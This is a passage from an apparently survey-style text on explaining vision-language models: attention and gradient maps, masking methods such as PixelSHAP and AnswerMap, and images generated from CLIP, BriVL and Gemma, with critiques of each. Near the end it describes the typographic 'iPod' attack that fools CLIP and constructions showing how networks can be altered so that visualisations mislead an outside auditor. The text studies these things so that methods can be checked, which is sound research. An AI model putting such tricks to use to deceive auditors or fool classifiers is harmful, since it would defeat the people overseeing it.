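Some of this disagreement may come from the inputs. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues' *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) found that the faithfulness of attention varies between inputs, and that often none of the attended regions is necessary by itself. This could happen in at least two ways. The attended regions may duplicate each other, like the two dogs in the earlier example, or the model may be answering from the question alone. Masking all the attended regions together helps distinguish these cases, because the answer should change in the first but not in the second.

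*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds this kind of check into its method. The method finds where in the network the attention map changes most between one layer and the next, and takes the map from just before that change. It uses this map only to select the most attended regions, then fills them with grey and measures how far the probability of one chosen word falls. The evidence is the size of that fall, and a small one suggests that the word came from the language model's expectations.

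Attention on the right region doesn't guarantee the right words. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases where the attention map covered the correct region but the text described the wrong attribute. This means the map for a wrong answer can look the same as the map for a right one.

### Explaining the words the model wrote

Raw attention does not show whether an attended region made a particular word more likely. Gradients can add this information, and the relevance rule from Chefer and colleagues combines attention with gradients for a single output. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) extends the rule to whole answers.

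For each generated token, GLIMPSE applies the rule with two changes. Heads whose attention coincides with positive gradients count for more than the others, instead of all counting equally. Layers count for more if their gradients are large and if they come late in the network. The result is one map per token, which GLIMPSE combines into a single map with the weights

β_t = p_t a_t / Σ_k p_k a_k

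Here p_t is the probability of token t and a_t is the average relevance of the question's tokens to it. For the answer "A baseball field", the weights might come out like this:

| Token | Probability p | Link to the question a | Product | Weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| "baseball" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| "field" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

If the model had given "baseball" a probability of only 0.30, the word's weight would fall to about 0.38. Shen designed the weighting this way to keep filler words and hallucinated details from diluting the combined map. But people often want an explanation of a low-probability word, and then that word's own map is more useful than the combined one.

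GLIMPSE needs one forward pass to write the answer and one backward pass for every token in it, so longer answers take more computation. Shen reports that GLIMPSE's maps agree with human attention on a set of visual questions better than earlier methods' maps do, with a rank correlation more than 46% higher. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but if a model based its answer on the floodlights, an accurate map would disagree with human attention.

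Token Activation Map (TAM), another method from 2025, doesn't use gradients. *AnswerMap* describes it as passing the model's internal vectors at the image positions through the output layer, which normally turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores for "baseball" at these positions form the map for that word. TAM requires a word to explain, so it can't produce a map for an answer that consists of coordinates.

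TAM resembles the patch-similarity maps for CLIP, and an objection that Zhao and colleagues raised to those maps also applies to TAM. The model writes its answer from the vector at the position where the next word belongs, and never uses the output layer's scores at the image positions. A bright infield therefore shows that the vector there is close to the word "baseball", but not that the infield caused the model to write that word.

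### Similarity maps in document search

Document search offers a case where patch similarities do enter the score. ColPali, a retrieval model built on a multimodal language model, turns a page into one vector per patch and a query into one vector per token. The relevance of a page is

score = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

where q_i is the vector of query token i and d_j the vector of patch j. Each query token thus contributes its similarity with the best-matching patch. ColPali's heat maps show the similarity of one query token with every patch on the page.

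Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, argue that these maps mislead because, as with CLIP, a match can appear at a patch whose vector took its information from elsewhere on the page. They also object that similarity has no direct link to the model's decision. This is too strong for ColPali, where the brightest patch supplies exactly that token's share of the score. The other patches supply none of it, so if the two highest similarities are 0.50 and 0.49, both patches look equally important on the map but only the first contributes to the score.

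Their test uses artificial pages on which a single patch matters. In the easiest version, this patch is black and all the others are white. In the harder versions, it contains a word, and the rest of the page is blank, repeats a different word or holds filler text. The researchers moved the patch to every position on the grid and recorded whether it was the brightest on the map. They tested ColPali, a similar retrieval model called ColQwen, and Gemma 3, which has no special training for retrieval.

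The black patch was never the brightest point in ColPali's map, although it usually ranked near the top. A ring-shaped area near the bottom left behaved differently from the rest of the page, and the researchers traced this difference to faulty vectors from ColPali's image encoder. When the page held a single word, ColQwen's accuracy also depended on the word's position, ranging from 0% to 50%.

The maps became more accurate as the pages resembled real documents more closely. A black square on white paper is very unlike what a document model saw in training, so failing to find it is weak evidence about how well the maps work on contracts or reports. The position effects, such as the one in the bottom left corner, are more worrying because they could also occur on real pages. The study measures localisation but does not test whether masking patches changes the score. Zimmermann and Boussard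 recommend gradients, attention or other attribution methods instead, though they also cite evidence that attention often fails to show what was important.

### Masking whole objects

All the maps described so far require access to the model's internals, which the makers of commercial models rarely provide. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) introduces PixelSHAP, a method that uses only the model's answers. A separate segmentation model outlines the objects in the photograph. PixelSHAP then hides various combinations of these objects and runs the model again with the same question. A text-embedding model turns the original answer and each new one into vectors, and the cosine between the two measures how much the answer has changed.

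PixelSHAP divides the change among the objects with Shapley values. Like the Banzhaf interactions used for CLIP, these come from the theory of cooperative games. One imagines adding the objects to the scene one at a time, records how much each raises the similarity to the original answer, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive. Suppose the photograph contains a player and a bat:

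| Visible objects | Similarity to the original answer |
|---|---|
| Player and bat | 1.0 |
| Player only | 0.8 |
| Bat only | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.4 |

The player adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.35. The bat adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its value is 0.25. Together they account for the full difference of 0.6. With many objects there are too many combinations to try them all, so PixelSHAP hides each object alone and then samples some combinations at random. Goldshmidt says it needs only slightly more queries than there are objects. With so few combinations, it could still miss two dogs if either one alone is enough to produce the same answer.

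How to hide an object turned out to matter. Cutting along the outline leaves a silhouette that the model may recognise, while a rectangular box can cover parts of the neighbours. Goldshmidt's compromise is a box that leaves the neighbouring objects visible. The table shows how often the most important object according to PixelSHAP was the one the question was about:

| Model | Exact outline | Box | Box that spares neighbours |
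|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Always choosing the most central object would score 37.5%. GPT-4o wrote the questions and named the object that each one required, so the percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o's choices. If a model answered correctly without relying on the named object, the test would count this as a failure of the method. Goldshmidt interprets the two commercial models' higher scores as a sign that they attend more precisely, but the scores could also be higher because the method works better on those models.

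PixelSHAP compares answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which can be misleading. "The bat is red" and "the bat is blue" are likely to have similar embeddings, although only one can be right, and a harmless rewording also lowers the similarity. For short answers, it's safer to use the probability of the original answer where the model provides it. PixelSHAP can also only test objects that the segmentation model marks, so if the floodlights aren't marked, it can't find that the answer depended on them.

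### AnswerMap, a map made from strips

*AnswerMap* also works from outside the model, but it needs the probabilities of the first token of an answer. It reverses the usual masking procedure by showing parts of the image alone. For an 8 by 8 map, the steps are:

1. Cut the image into 8 horizontal strips and, separately, into 8 vertical ones.
2. Show each strip to the model without the rest of the image, and ask whether the thing in the query is present, to be answered yes or no.
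3. Read off the scores z_yes and z_no that the model gives to the two answers as its first token, and convert them into a probability: p = e^z_yes / (e^z_yes + e^z_no).
4. Give the cell in row i and column j the product of the two probabilities, M_ij = p_i × p_j.

This takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for covering each of the 64 cells in turn and running the full image once. A 3 by 3 example for the query "the pitcher", with invented probabilities, shows how the product works. The top row gives the probabilities for the vertical strips, and the first column gives those for the horizontal strips.

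| | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| **0.2** | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| **0.9** | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The pitcher is in the middle of the bottom row, where the two strips with confident answers cross. If a second pitcher were warming up at the top right, the top row and the right-hand column would both rise to 0.9. Four cells would then reach 0.81, two of which contain no pitcher. This happens because the strips show which rows and columns contain the object but not how to pair them, a flaw the researchers acknowledge.

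Finer strips don't necessarily give a better map. On a set of 296 examples, agreement with the model's pointing peaked at 6 strips in each direction and had almost disappeared at 40, presumably because a thin strip shows too little for the model to recognise anything. The researchers therefore also combine a 3 by 3 map with a 5 by 5 map by enlarging both and multiplying them. This takes the same 16 queries, and because the two grids share no inner boundaries, the combined map divides each side of the image into seven parts.

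### Testing the strips

The first of the two tests in *AnswerMap* prompts the model for the coordinates of the thing in the query. The score, AUC, is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing this point above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. The second test fills the 8 brightest of the 64 cells with grey, repeats the question, and counts how many of the answers that were correct with the full image change.

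These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The pointing test used 800 object descriptions from the RefCOCOg benchmark. The deletion test used 400 TextVQA questions about text in photographs and 800 GQA questions about objects and their relations.

| Method | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
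| AnswerMap, 3 by 3 with 5 by 5 | 0.853 | 52.3% | – |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance rule | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The order was much the same on two other sets of descriptions. The strip map was flat and scored exactly 0.5 with a blank image, and it scored 0.475 with another example's image. The map's shape therefore comes from the image, not the wording of the query.

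The researchers attribute attention's low score of 0.38 to sinks, but sinks scattered at random should give a score near 0.5. A score this low means that the place the model pointed at received less attention than most other places. The border bias that Berger and colleagues found could explain this, because the objects in such photographs tend to be near the middle. The low score also comes from only one model. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer scored 0.634, though the strips still did better, with 0.823.

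AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in the deletion test is also uncertain. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the lead was 4.6 percentage points, or at most 18 questions, which could well be chance. For the other three models tested, it was between 0.4 and 0.8 points. The results do show that AnswerMap matches occlusion on deletion with a quarter of the queries. It took 0.41 seconds per map, while occlusion took 1.80.

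The pointing test assumes that the model's coordinates reflect the information it uses to answer. Both the coordinates and the strip answers come from asking the model where something is, so they may agree even if the model used different information to answer in words. The test also needs a model that can point, and Lingshu-7B, a medical model, gave no readable coordinates for 30% of the descriptions. Its strip map placed the object correctly in 57.7% of cases, compared with 46.7% for its pointing.

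The deletion test measures dependence more directly, but a changed answer doesn't mean that the marked region contains the object in question. The researchers asked whether named objects were present in photographs. When the model had wrongly answered yes, greying the marked region reversed the answer in 69.5% of cases, compared with 41.0% for correct answers. A model that reports a fork because the photograph shows a plate would behave this way, since hiding the plate removes the cause of the mistake.

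The two tests also measure something different from the strips. Showing a strip alone tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, while deletion tests whether the removed part is necessary. Sufficiency and necessity coincide when the evidence is all in one place, as it often is with a printed word in TextVQA. But a model that needs both the bat and the ball to answer yes may answer no to every strip if none contains both, even though deleting either would change its answer.

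Another limit is that the map doesn't depend on the model's answer. The strip question contains the user's query exactly as the benchmark gives it, but not the answer, so the map stays the same whether the model reads the name on a shirt correctly or gets it wrong. The map shows where the question's subject seems to be, but it can't show why the model chose one answer over another. TAM and GLIMPSE at least start from the words the model wrote.

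The strip maps still have practical uses. A map's highest value separated correct from hallucinated claims that an object was present with an AUC of 0.833, across 4,006 claims, of which 223 were false. Giving the model an enlarged crop of the marked region as well as the full image helped less, raising accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions from 91.6% to 92.4%. According to the abstract, the map's region "fixes half of the model's wrong answers", but there were only 42 wrong answers, a random crop corrected 38% of them, and the map's crop also made some right answers wrong.

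The shape of the map depends on the image, because the question is the same for every strip and only the image content can make one brighter than another. The researchers argue that their procedure therefore guarantees reliance on the image, but the answer the model gives in ordinary use can still come from the question alone. When they removed the whole image to find out which answers had needed it, the map's highest value predicted the result no better than chance (AUC 0.49).

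## Generating an image from a prompt

A network visualisation builds an image from scratch, so it needs only a text prompt, unlike a heat map, which needs a photograph to explain. The model scores the resulting image highly for the text, but a vast number of other images would score about as well.

### Raising the score one step at a time

For a two-encoder model, the basic procedure is:

1. Run the text through the text encoder once and keep its embedding t.
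2. Fill an image x with random noise.
3. Run x through the image encoder and compute the similarity score S.
4. Compute the gradient of S with respect to every pixel value.
5. Move each pixel value a little in the direction that raises S, and return to step 3.

The weights of both encoders stay frozen throughout.

An image with only two pixels shows the arithmetic. Suppose the image encoder passes the two values through unchanged and the text embedding is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The gradient of the cosine is then

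(t − S · x / ‖x‖) / ‖x‖

and each step adds half of it to the pixels:

| Step | Pixels | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | (0.00, 0.80) |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.40) | 0.85 | (−0.18, 0.45) |
| 2 | (0.91, 0.62) | 0.95 | (−0.16, 0.24) |
| 3 | (0.83, 0.74) | 0.98 | (−0.12, 0.13) |

The score approaches 1, but many images would score exactly 1, including those with pixel values (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.4). The starting point determines which of them the procedure finds.

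Fort and Whitaker (2025) point out in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which the CLIP models they used compress into 512. A huge number of images therefore share nearly the same embedding. Some look like what the text describes, but plain gradient steps usually produce one that looks like noise to a person, even though it matches the text almost perfectly. These noise-like images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small pixel changes that fool a model.

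### Keeping the picture from turning into noise

To get a legible picture, researchers add an image prior. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, combine several. With V for the image encoder, T for the text encoder and p for the prompt, they look for the image x that maximises

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α TV(x) − β ‖x‖₁

In this formula, the penalties are subtracted, and A is a random alteration, such as a rotation or a change of colour. The program draws a new alteration at every step. A picture of a panda still looks like a panda after a small rotation, but a noise pattern that happens to fool the encoder usually stops fooling it. The program alters several copies of the image in different ways, and the same pixels have to work for all of them.

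TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has only 0.6, so the penalty favours smooth areas with few edges. The last term adds up the sizes of the pixel values and discourages large ones. Kazemi and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
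| Optimiser | Adam, with a learning rate of 0.1 |
| Number of steps | 3,400 |
| Resolution | 64 × 64 pixels at first, 128 × 128 from step 900, 224 × 224 from step 1,800 |
| Rotation, shift and scale | Up to 30 degrees, up to 10% of the image, and 0.7 to 1.2 times the size |
| Colour | Brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 0.4, hue by up to 0.1 |
| Random noise | Added with a probability of one half |

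Raising the resolution in stages probably acts as a further prior. A 64 by 64 image has only 12,288 values, too few for very fine patterns, so the rough layout has to form first. Most of the pictures come from CLIP's vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The prompt "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a picture that combined all the parts of the prompt, and "an interested person" produced someone with enlarged ears.

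Fort and Whitaker build the prior into the image itself. They write it as a sum of layers of every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

P_r is the layer with r by r pixels, resize enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the layers together, so it can change large shapes through a small layer instead of through thousands of separate pixels. It also shifts the image by up to 56 pixels and adds noise. With 32 altered copies per step, 100 steps are enough and take seconds on a single graphics processor.

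They show what each part of the method adds. Changing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Using random alterations and three CLIP models at once produced some structure, but not a coherent scene. Adding the layers made the picture look natural. They conclude that CLIP contains much richer knowledge about generating images than researchers had recognised. They support this by reporting that the balance of coarse and fine detail in their pictures matches that of natural photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding together layers of many sizes probably tends to produce that balance regardless of which images the model scores highly.

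The prompt may also include terms that the picture's caption omits. For one set of examples, Fort and Whitaker added 0.3 times the similarity with "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" to the score, and subtracted 0.3 times the similarity with "multiple exposure" and with "Optical Character Recognition". The added terms make the picture look polished, so dramatic lighting in a picture of a castle comes partly from them and not only from the model's idea of a castle. Subtracting the similarity with "Optical Character Recognition" keeps CLIP's gradients from writing the words of the prompt into the image. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models gave particularly bad pictures, for no obvious reason.

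Newer methods mostly produce images faster or make them look better. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) produced meaningful images in fewer steps than Kazemi and colleagues' method on the two prompts it shows. *VITAL* (2025), which generates pictures for the classes of ordinary image classifiers, reports that most earlier methods produce highly repetitive patterns. A zero-shot classifier correctly identified the class of 69.11% of real ImageNet photographs, but only 12.87% of the pictures that MACO, an earlier method, generated from a ResNet50. *VITAL*'s pictures are cleaner, but it reports that every method, including its own, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

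### BriVL's pictures of abstract words

Fei and colleagues applied the procedure to BriVL, which they had trained on about 650 million pairs of images and Chinese texts from news sites, encyclopedias and social media. They removed pornographic and sensitive material but didn't require the text to describe the image, so a photograph of friends enjoying themselves might come with the words "What a nice day!" They expected the model to learn about moods and abstract ideas from these loose matches, since such things seldom appear in literal captions.

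Their version starts from a noise image of 600 by 600 pixels and minimises

L = −cos(image embedding, text embedding)

The published algorithm has no random alterations and no penalties, which makes the legibility of the pictures rather surprising, given how plain gradient steps turn out with CLIP. This is what Fei and colleagues see in some of the results, with the prompts translated into English:

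| Prompt | What the picture contains |
|---|---|
| "nature" | Plants such as grass |
| "time" | A clock |
| "science" | A face with glasses, and a conical flask |
| "dream" | Clouds, and a bridge leading to a door |
| "Every cloud has a silver lining." | Sunlight behind dark clouds, with waves and a ship-like object |
| "Let life be beautiful like summer flowers." | A flowering shrub |
| "mountains with snow" | White and blue ground around trees |
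| "mountains with waterfall" | Falling blue water, with vapour |

They go further with the proverb about clouds, where they suggest that the ship and the waves show danger at sea and so express the proverb's implicit meaning as well as its literal one. But they knew the proverb when they looked at the picture, and people find a "ship-like object" more easily when they are looking for one. It would be better to show the picture to people who don't know the prompt and ask them what it contains, or to have them pick the prompt from a list.

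The mountain series is more convincing because the prompts share most of their wording. If the only change to the prompt is from "snow" to "waterfall", and the picture changes from white ground to falling water, the new word is a likely cause. But the starting noise could also cause some of the difference, so each prompt needs several runs.

Fei and colleagues also maximised the similarity score together with the activation of a single neuron, a channel in the last layer before the image encoder's pooling step. With "forest" as the text, three channels gave three different pictures, and the same happened with "mountains". They infer that different neurons capture different aspects of a text's meaning. For the pictures to support this, those made for one channel from several starting images should resemble each other more than they resemble those for another channel. Otherwise the variety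 could come from the noise.

### What a pretrained generator adds

Pictures made directly from pixels can be hard to interpret, and Fei and colleagues therefore made a second set with VQGAN, an image generator. VQGAN builds an image from a grid of codes, each taken from a fixed codebook of 1,024 entries. A convolutional network turns the grid into pixels. The procedure starts from a random grid U and repeats these steps:

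1. Generate an image g(U) from the codes.
2. Compute its similarity score with the text.
3. Trace the gradient back through BriVL's image encoder and the generator, and adjust the codes to raise the score.
4. Replace each adjusted code with the nearest entry in the codebook.

BriVL and VQGAN both stay frozen. Others had paired CLIP with VQGAN in the same way, and according to Fort and Whitaker this combination, VQGAN-CLIP, became popular for making and editing artistic images.

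In this version, the generator fills in whatever the text and image encoders don't determine. VQGAN learned from ImageNet's photographs how fur, water and foliage look and which shapes usually go together, and BriVL's gradients can only steer it towards images it is able to make. If the similarity score rises a little when something green appears in the lower half of the image, VQGAN may turn the green into detailed grass, with blades and shadows that BriVL did not influence. Fei and colleagues similarly write that the pictures made from pixels show BriVL's own "primitive visual understanding", while the VQGAN pictures follow the distribution of ImageNet and are easier for people to understand.

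They don't always keep to this distinction. In one example, they generated four images separately from four connected sentences, and the images shared a style. They credit BriVL's training, because it doesn't neglect backgrounds that captions leave out. But the same generator made all four images, which alone could explain the shared style. Four unrelated sentences would have been a useful control.

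Their comparison with CLIP is better in this respect because both models guided the same VQGAN, so differences between their pictures are unlikely to come from the generator. CLIP's pictures contained more cartoon-like elements and tended to put objects side by side, while BriVL's looked more like photographs and were more coherent. Fei and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's training data contained more cartoons and more literal captions. That is possible, but they compared only four prompts, and the two models also differ in language and architecture.

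To see what the generator itself contributes to an image, one can run it without the prompt, either from random codes or steered towards an empty string, and look for features that appear anyway. Comparing the results with those of a second generator trained on different data also helps. If "baseball field" produces mown stripes with both generators, and also when the pixels are optimised directly without a generator, the stripes probably come from the model under study.

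### Drawing from inside a language model

Multimodal language models have no single image embedding to match with a text. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found a substitute inside the 34-layer, 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the vector at the word's position in a chosen layer and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. This removes what all words have in common, which would otherwise dominate the cosine similarity. They represented the image by its patch vectors in the same layer, minus the average patch vector of a grey image, and gave more weight to patches that resembled the target or lay near the centre. They then used Fort and Whitaker's sum of layers, with 600 steps, to make an image whose vector pointed in the same direction as the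 word's.

Because a high cosine can also come from noise, they asked another model, GPT-5, what each picture showed. In the easier version of the test, the question named the category, for example "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?". Earlier work had found that representations of words and images become similar only in the middle or late layers, but GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1.

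An outside judge is an improvement on the researcher's own eye, but the hint makes the task much easier. A judge who knows that the answer is a season will guess correctly a quarter of the time, and there were only four seasons to test. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals, so they are the best evidence for the claim about layer 1. Gemma's separate vision encoder has already finished processing the image by that layer, so the result doesn't mean that the language model needs only one layer to interpret pixels.

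Wybitul and colleagues point out that a success is stronger evidence than a failure, which is true of every method in this section. A recognisable picture of Jupiter is evidence that the word and the image share a direction in that layer, but a failure to produce one may only mean that the optimisation went badly, so their percentages are lower bounds. The priors can also be too strict and rule out a real match that doesn't look the way the method favours.

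### Starting from a neuron instead of a prompt

Researchers can also use the same optimisation to visualise what excites a chosen neuron, by maximising the neuron's activation, which requires no text. They usually examine the resulting pictures alongside the real images that activate the neuron most.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP in this way and found neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. Their first example, found by looking through real images, was a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to pictures of the character and to the written word "spider". Goh developed a visualisation method that draws separate pictures for different facets of a neuron, since a single picture would show only one facet or mix them up. Some neurons combined subjects in a way that resembles human prejudice, including one that responds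 to both terrorism and Islam.

The discovery that CLIP reads words in images led to a simple attack. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a photograph of a meerkat. The classifier gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%, "weasel" 0.5%, and the correct answer, "meerkat", 0.2%.

The news site The Decoder reported that CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" for an iPod. It also mistook a poodle for a piggy bank when dollar signs covered the picture, because the signs activated a neuron for money. The second example tests the neuron's effect as well as what activates it. The researchers added dollar signs, which activate the neuron, and the classification changed as one would expect from a neuron for money.

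The attack also explains why Fort and Whitaker had to subtract "Optical Character Recognition". If written words raise the similarity score, gradient steps will add them to the image. A picture for "baseball field" that contains the letters BASEBALL can score highly with CLIP but reveals little about whether the model links the phrase with grass or bases. Suppressing the letters makes the picture more informative about those other features, but hides one that the model uses.

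### A hundred pictures of a successful student

Kazemi and colleagues used generated pictures to look for social bias. They made 100 images for the prompt "A successful student in university", each from a different starting point, and had another CLIP model sort them into "man" and "woman". It classed 98 as men. They repeated this for other prompts that don't mention gender:

| Prompt, shortened | Classed as women, out of 100 |
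|---|---|
| Successful student | 2 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| Thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 |
| Firefighter | 1 |
| Construction worker | 1 |
| Mechanic | 3 |
| Nurse | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 100 |
| Midwife | 100 |

Judging by the table, CLIP seems to associate people with men by default, except in a few jobs that it strongly associates with women. The table doesn't support a particular link between success and men, because the pictures of thieves and badly paid workers were almost all classed as men too.

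The judge is a weakness because it was a CLIP model with a slightly different vision transformer, so it may share the bias under study. It might label a vague figure in a lecture hall "man" because of the lecture hall. It also had to choose one of two answers, even when the picture was unclear. When the prompt named a gender, the judge's answer matched it almost every time, but that only shows that the judge can handle clear cases. Using human judges who don't know the prompt and may answer "can't tell" would remove much of this doubt.

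The figure of 98 is also a poor measure of the size of the bias, because maximisation can turn a slight preference into a nearly uniform result. Suppose the best pictures of a male student score 0.301 and the best pictures of a female student score 0.300. A procedure that always looks for a higher score could produce a picture of a man in nearly every run, yet a zero-shot classifier with its scale set to 100 would turn the same difference into probabilities of about 52% and 48%. One can measure the preference itself by comparing the prompt's similarity to matched photographs of male and female students.

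Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP doesn't normally generate images, so the biases they found when using it as a generator may not appear when people use it for classification or search. They regard the pictures mainly as clues to the training data and as a list of problems for developers to check.

They also found that a picture can contain more than its prompt. In three separate attempts, an automatic safety checker flagged images produced from "A beautiful landscape" as sexual. In a list of 11,913 words, those closest to the prompt's embedding were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the finished image's embedding included many insults and obscenities. They take CLIP's tendency to produce such images as a sign that OpenAI's training data contained a considerable amount of sexual material. This is plausible, and the number of flagged images did change with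 the training data. For one actress's name, the checker flagged 94 of 100 pictures from OpenAI's CLIP and 43 from a version trained on the public LAION-2B collection. But an optimised image is unlike any image the encoder was trained on, so the words nearest to it may not reflect an association that matters for real landscapes.

### A legible picture doesn't mean a better model

One model may produce a clearer picture than another without knowing more. Kazemi and colleagues come close to concluding otherwise when they compare three CLIP models of the same design. The model trained on 400 million pairs gave much better images than those trained on 12 million and 15 million, which they suggest is due to the amount of data.

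Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found a large difference in legibility with another cause. They started with ordinary CLIP models and made them robust, meaning that small changes to the pixels no longer shift the embedding much. One of their training methods minimises

max over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

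where φ_orig is the original image encoder, φ is the new one, and δ is a change of at most 4/255 to any pixel value, about 1.6% of the range. For each training image, the method looks for the small change that does the most damage. It then adjusts φ until even the damaged image gets the embedding that the original encoder gave to the clean one. This training uses ImageNet's photographs and no texts at all.

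They then ran the plain procedure on both models, starting from a noisy grey image and maximising its similarity with a prompt. The ordinary model mainly produced noise, while the robust one produced recognisable objects, famous paintings and public figures. Since the extra training involved no captions, the robust model's links between words and images must come mostly from the original CLIP. The original model's noisy images therefore don't show that it lacked those links.

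The gradients explain this difference. In an ordinary encoder, tiny changes scattered over the image can raise the score quickly, so the procedure makes those changes. Robust training prevents this, so the score rises only when larger, more visible features change. Randomly altering the image has a similar effect without changing the model, and Croce and colleagues used this method to get meaningful pictures from ordinary CLIP too, though of lower quality. It is not fully clear why BriVL produces legible pictures. Its largely convolutional image encoder doesn't seem to be the reason, since the ordinary CLIP model that produced noise here was also largely convolutional.

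The robust models produced clearer pictures but classified unaltered images less accurately than the original models. They are also different networks, so we can't assume that their pictures show what the original models use. For example, a feature in a robust model's picture of a ballpark may be one that the original model hardly uses because it relies on finer patterns instead.

Croce and colleagues also tried to recover a photograph from its image embedding, and this gave more realistic results than starting from a text. They suspect the cause is the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space. If they are right, moving an image's embedding closer to a text embedding also moves it away from the region where real photographs lie.

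### Pictures that don't match what the network does

A clear picture can still misrepresent how a network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved this by building networks in which the picture is unrelated to that processing. They worked with image classifiers, but their arguments concern any picture made by maximising an output.

Their first construction exploits the fact that an image growing out of noise looks nothing like a photograph. They trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a visualisation, and it was right 99.49% of the time. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. The new unit A combines them, with k as a very large number:

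B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

Some invented values show the result:

| Input | E | D (doughnut) | F (feather) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise at the start of a visualisation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

On photographs, A behaves like the feather unit and does not respond to doughnuts. During a visualisation, it passes on only the doughnut unit's value, so the gradient steps produce an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced D with a fixed pattern to make units whose visualisation was the Mona Lisa. When they altered every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

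The second construction doesn't need the extra classifier. It adds filters that are inactive for every natural image and respond only to the unusually strong activations that visualisations cause. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the visualisations of all 512 units then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Both tricks require someone to alter the network, so they matter most when an outside auditor relies on such pictures. A company could use either trick to hide an unwanted behaviour from a regulator, although Geirhos and colleagues consider this rarely plausible at present.

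They then looked at an unaltered Inception-V1. If a picture of the class "cat" explained how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do throughout the network. They measured this in every layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

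Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture can show the right object without matching a photograph in the earliest layers, which respond to colours and edges. But they point out that the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. The result applies to one classifier and one visualisation method from 2017. Pictures from CLIP with stronger priors might do better, and they could be tested in the same way, for example by comparing a generated ballpark with photographs of ballparks.

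Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what such pictures could tell us even if the optimisation worked perfectly. Let f be the output of a unit, and suppose we know the image that makes f largest, the image that makes it smallest, and both values. If we guess that f for a new image is halfway between those values, we will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether the new value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

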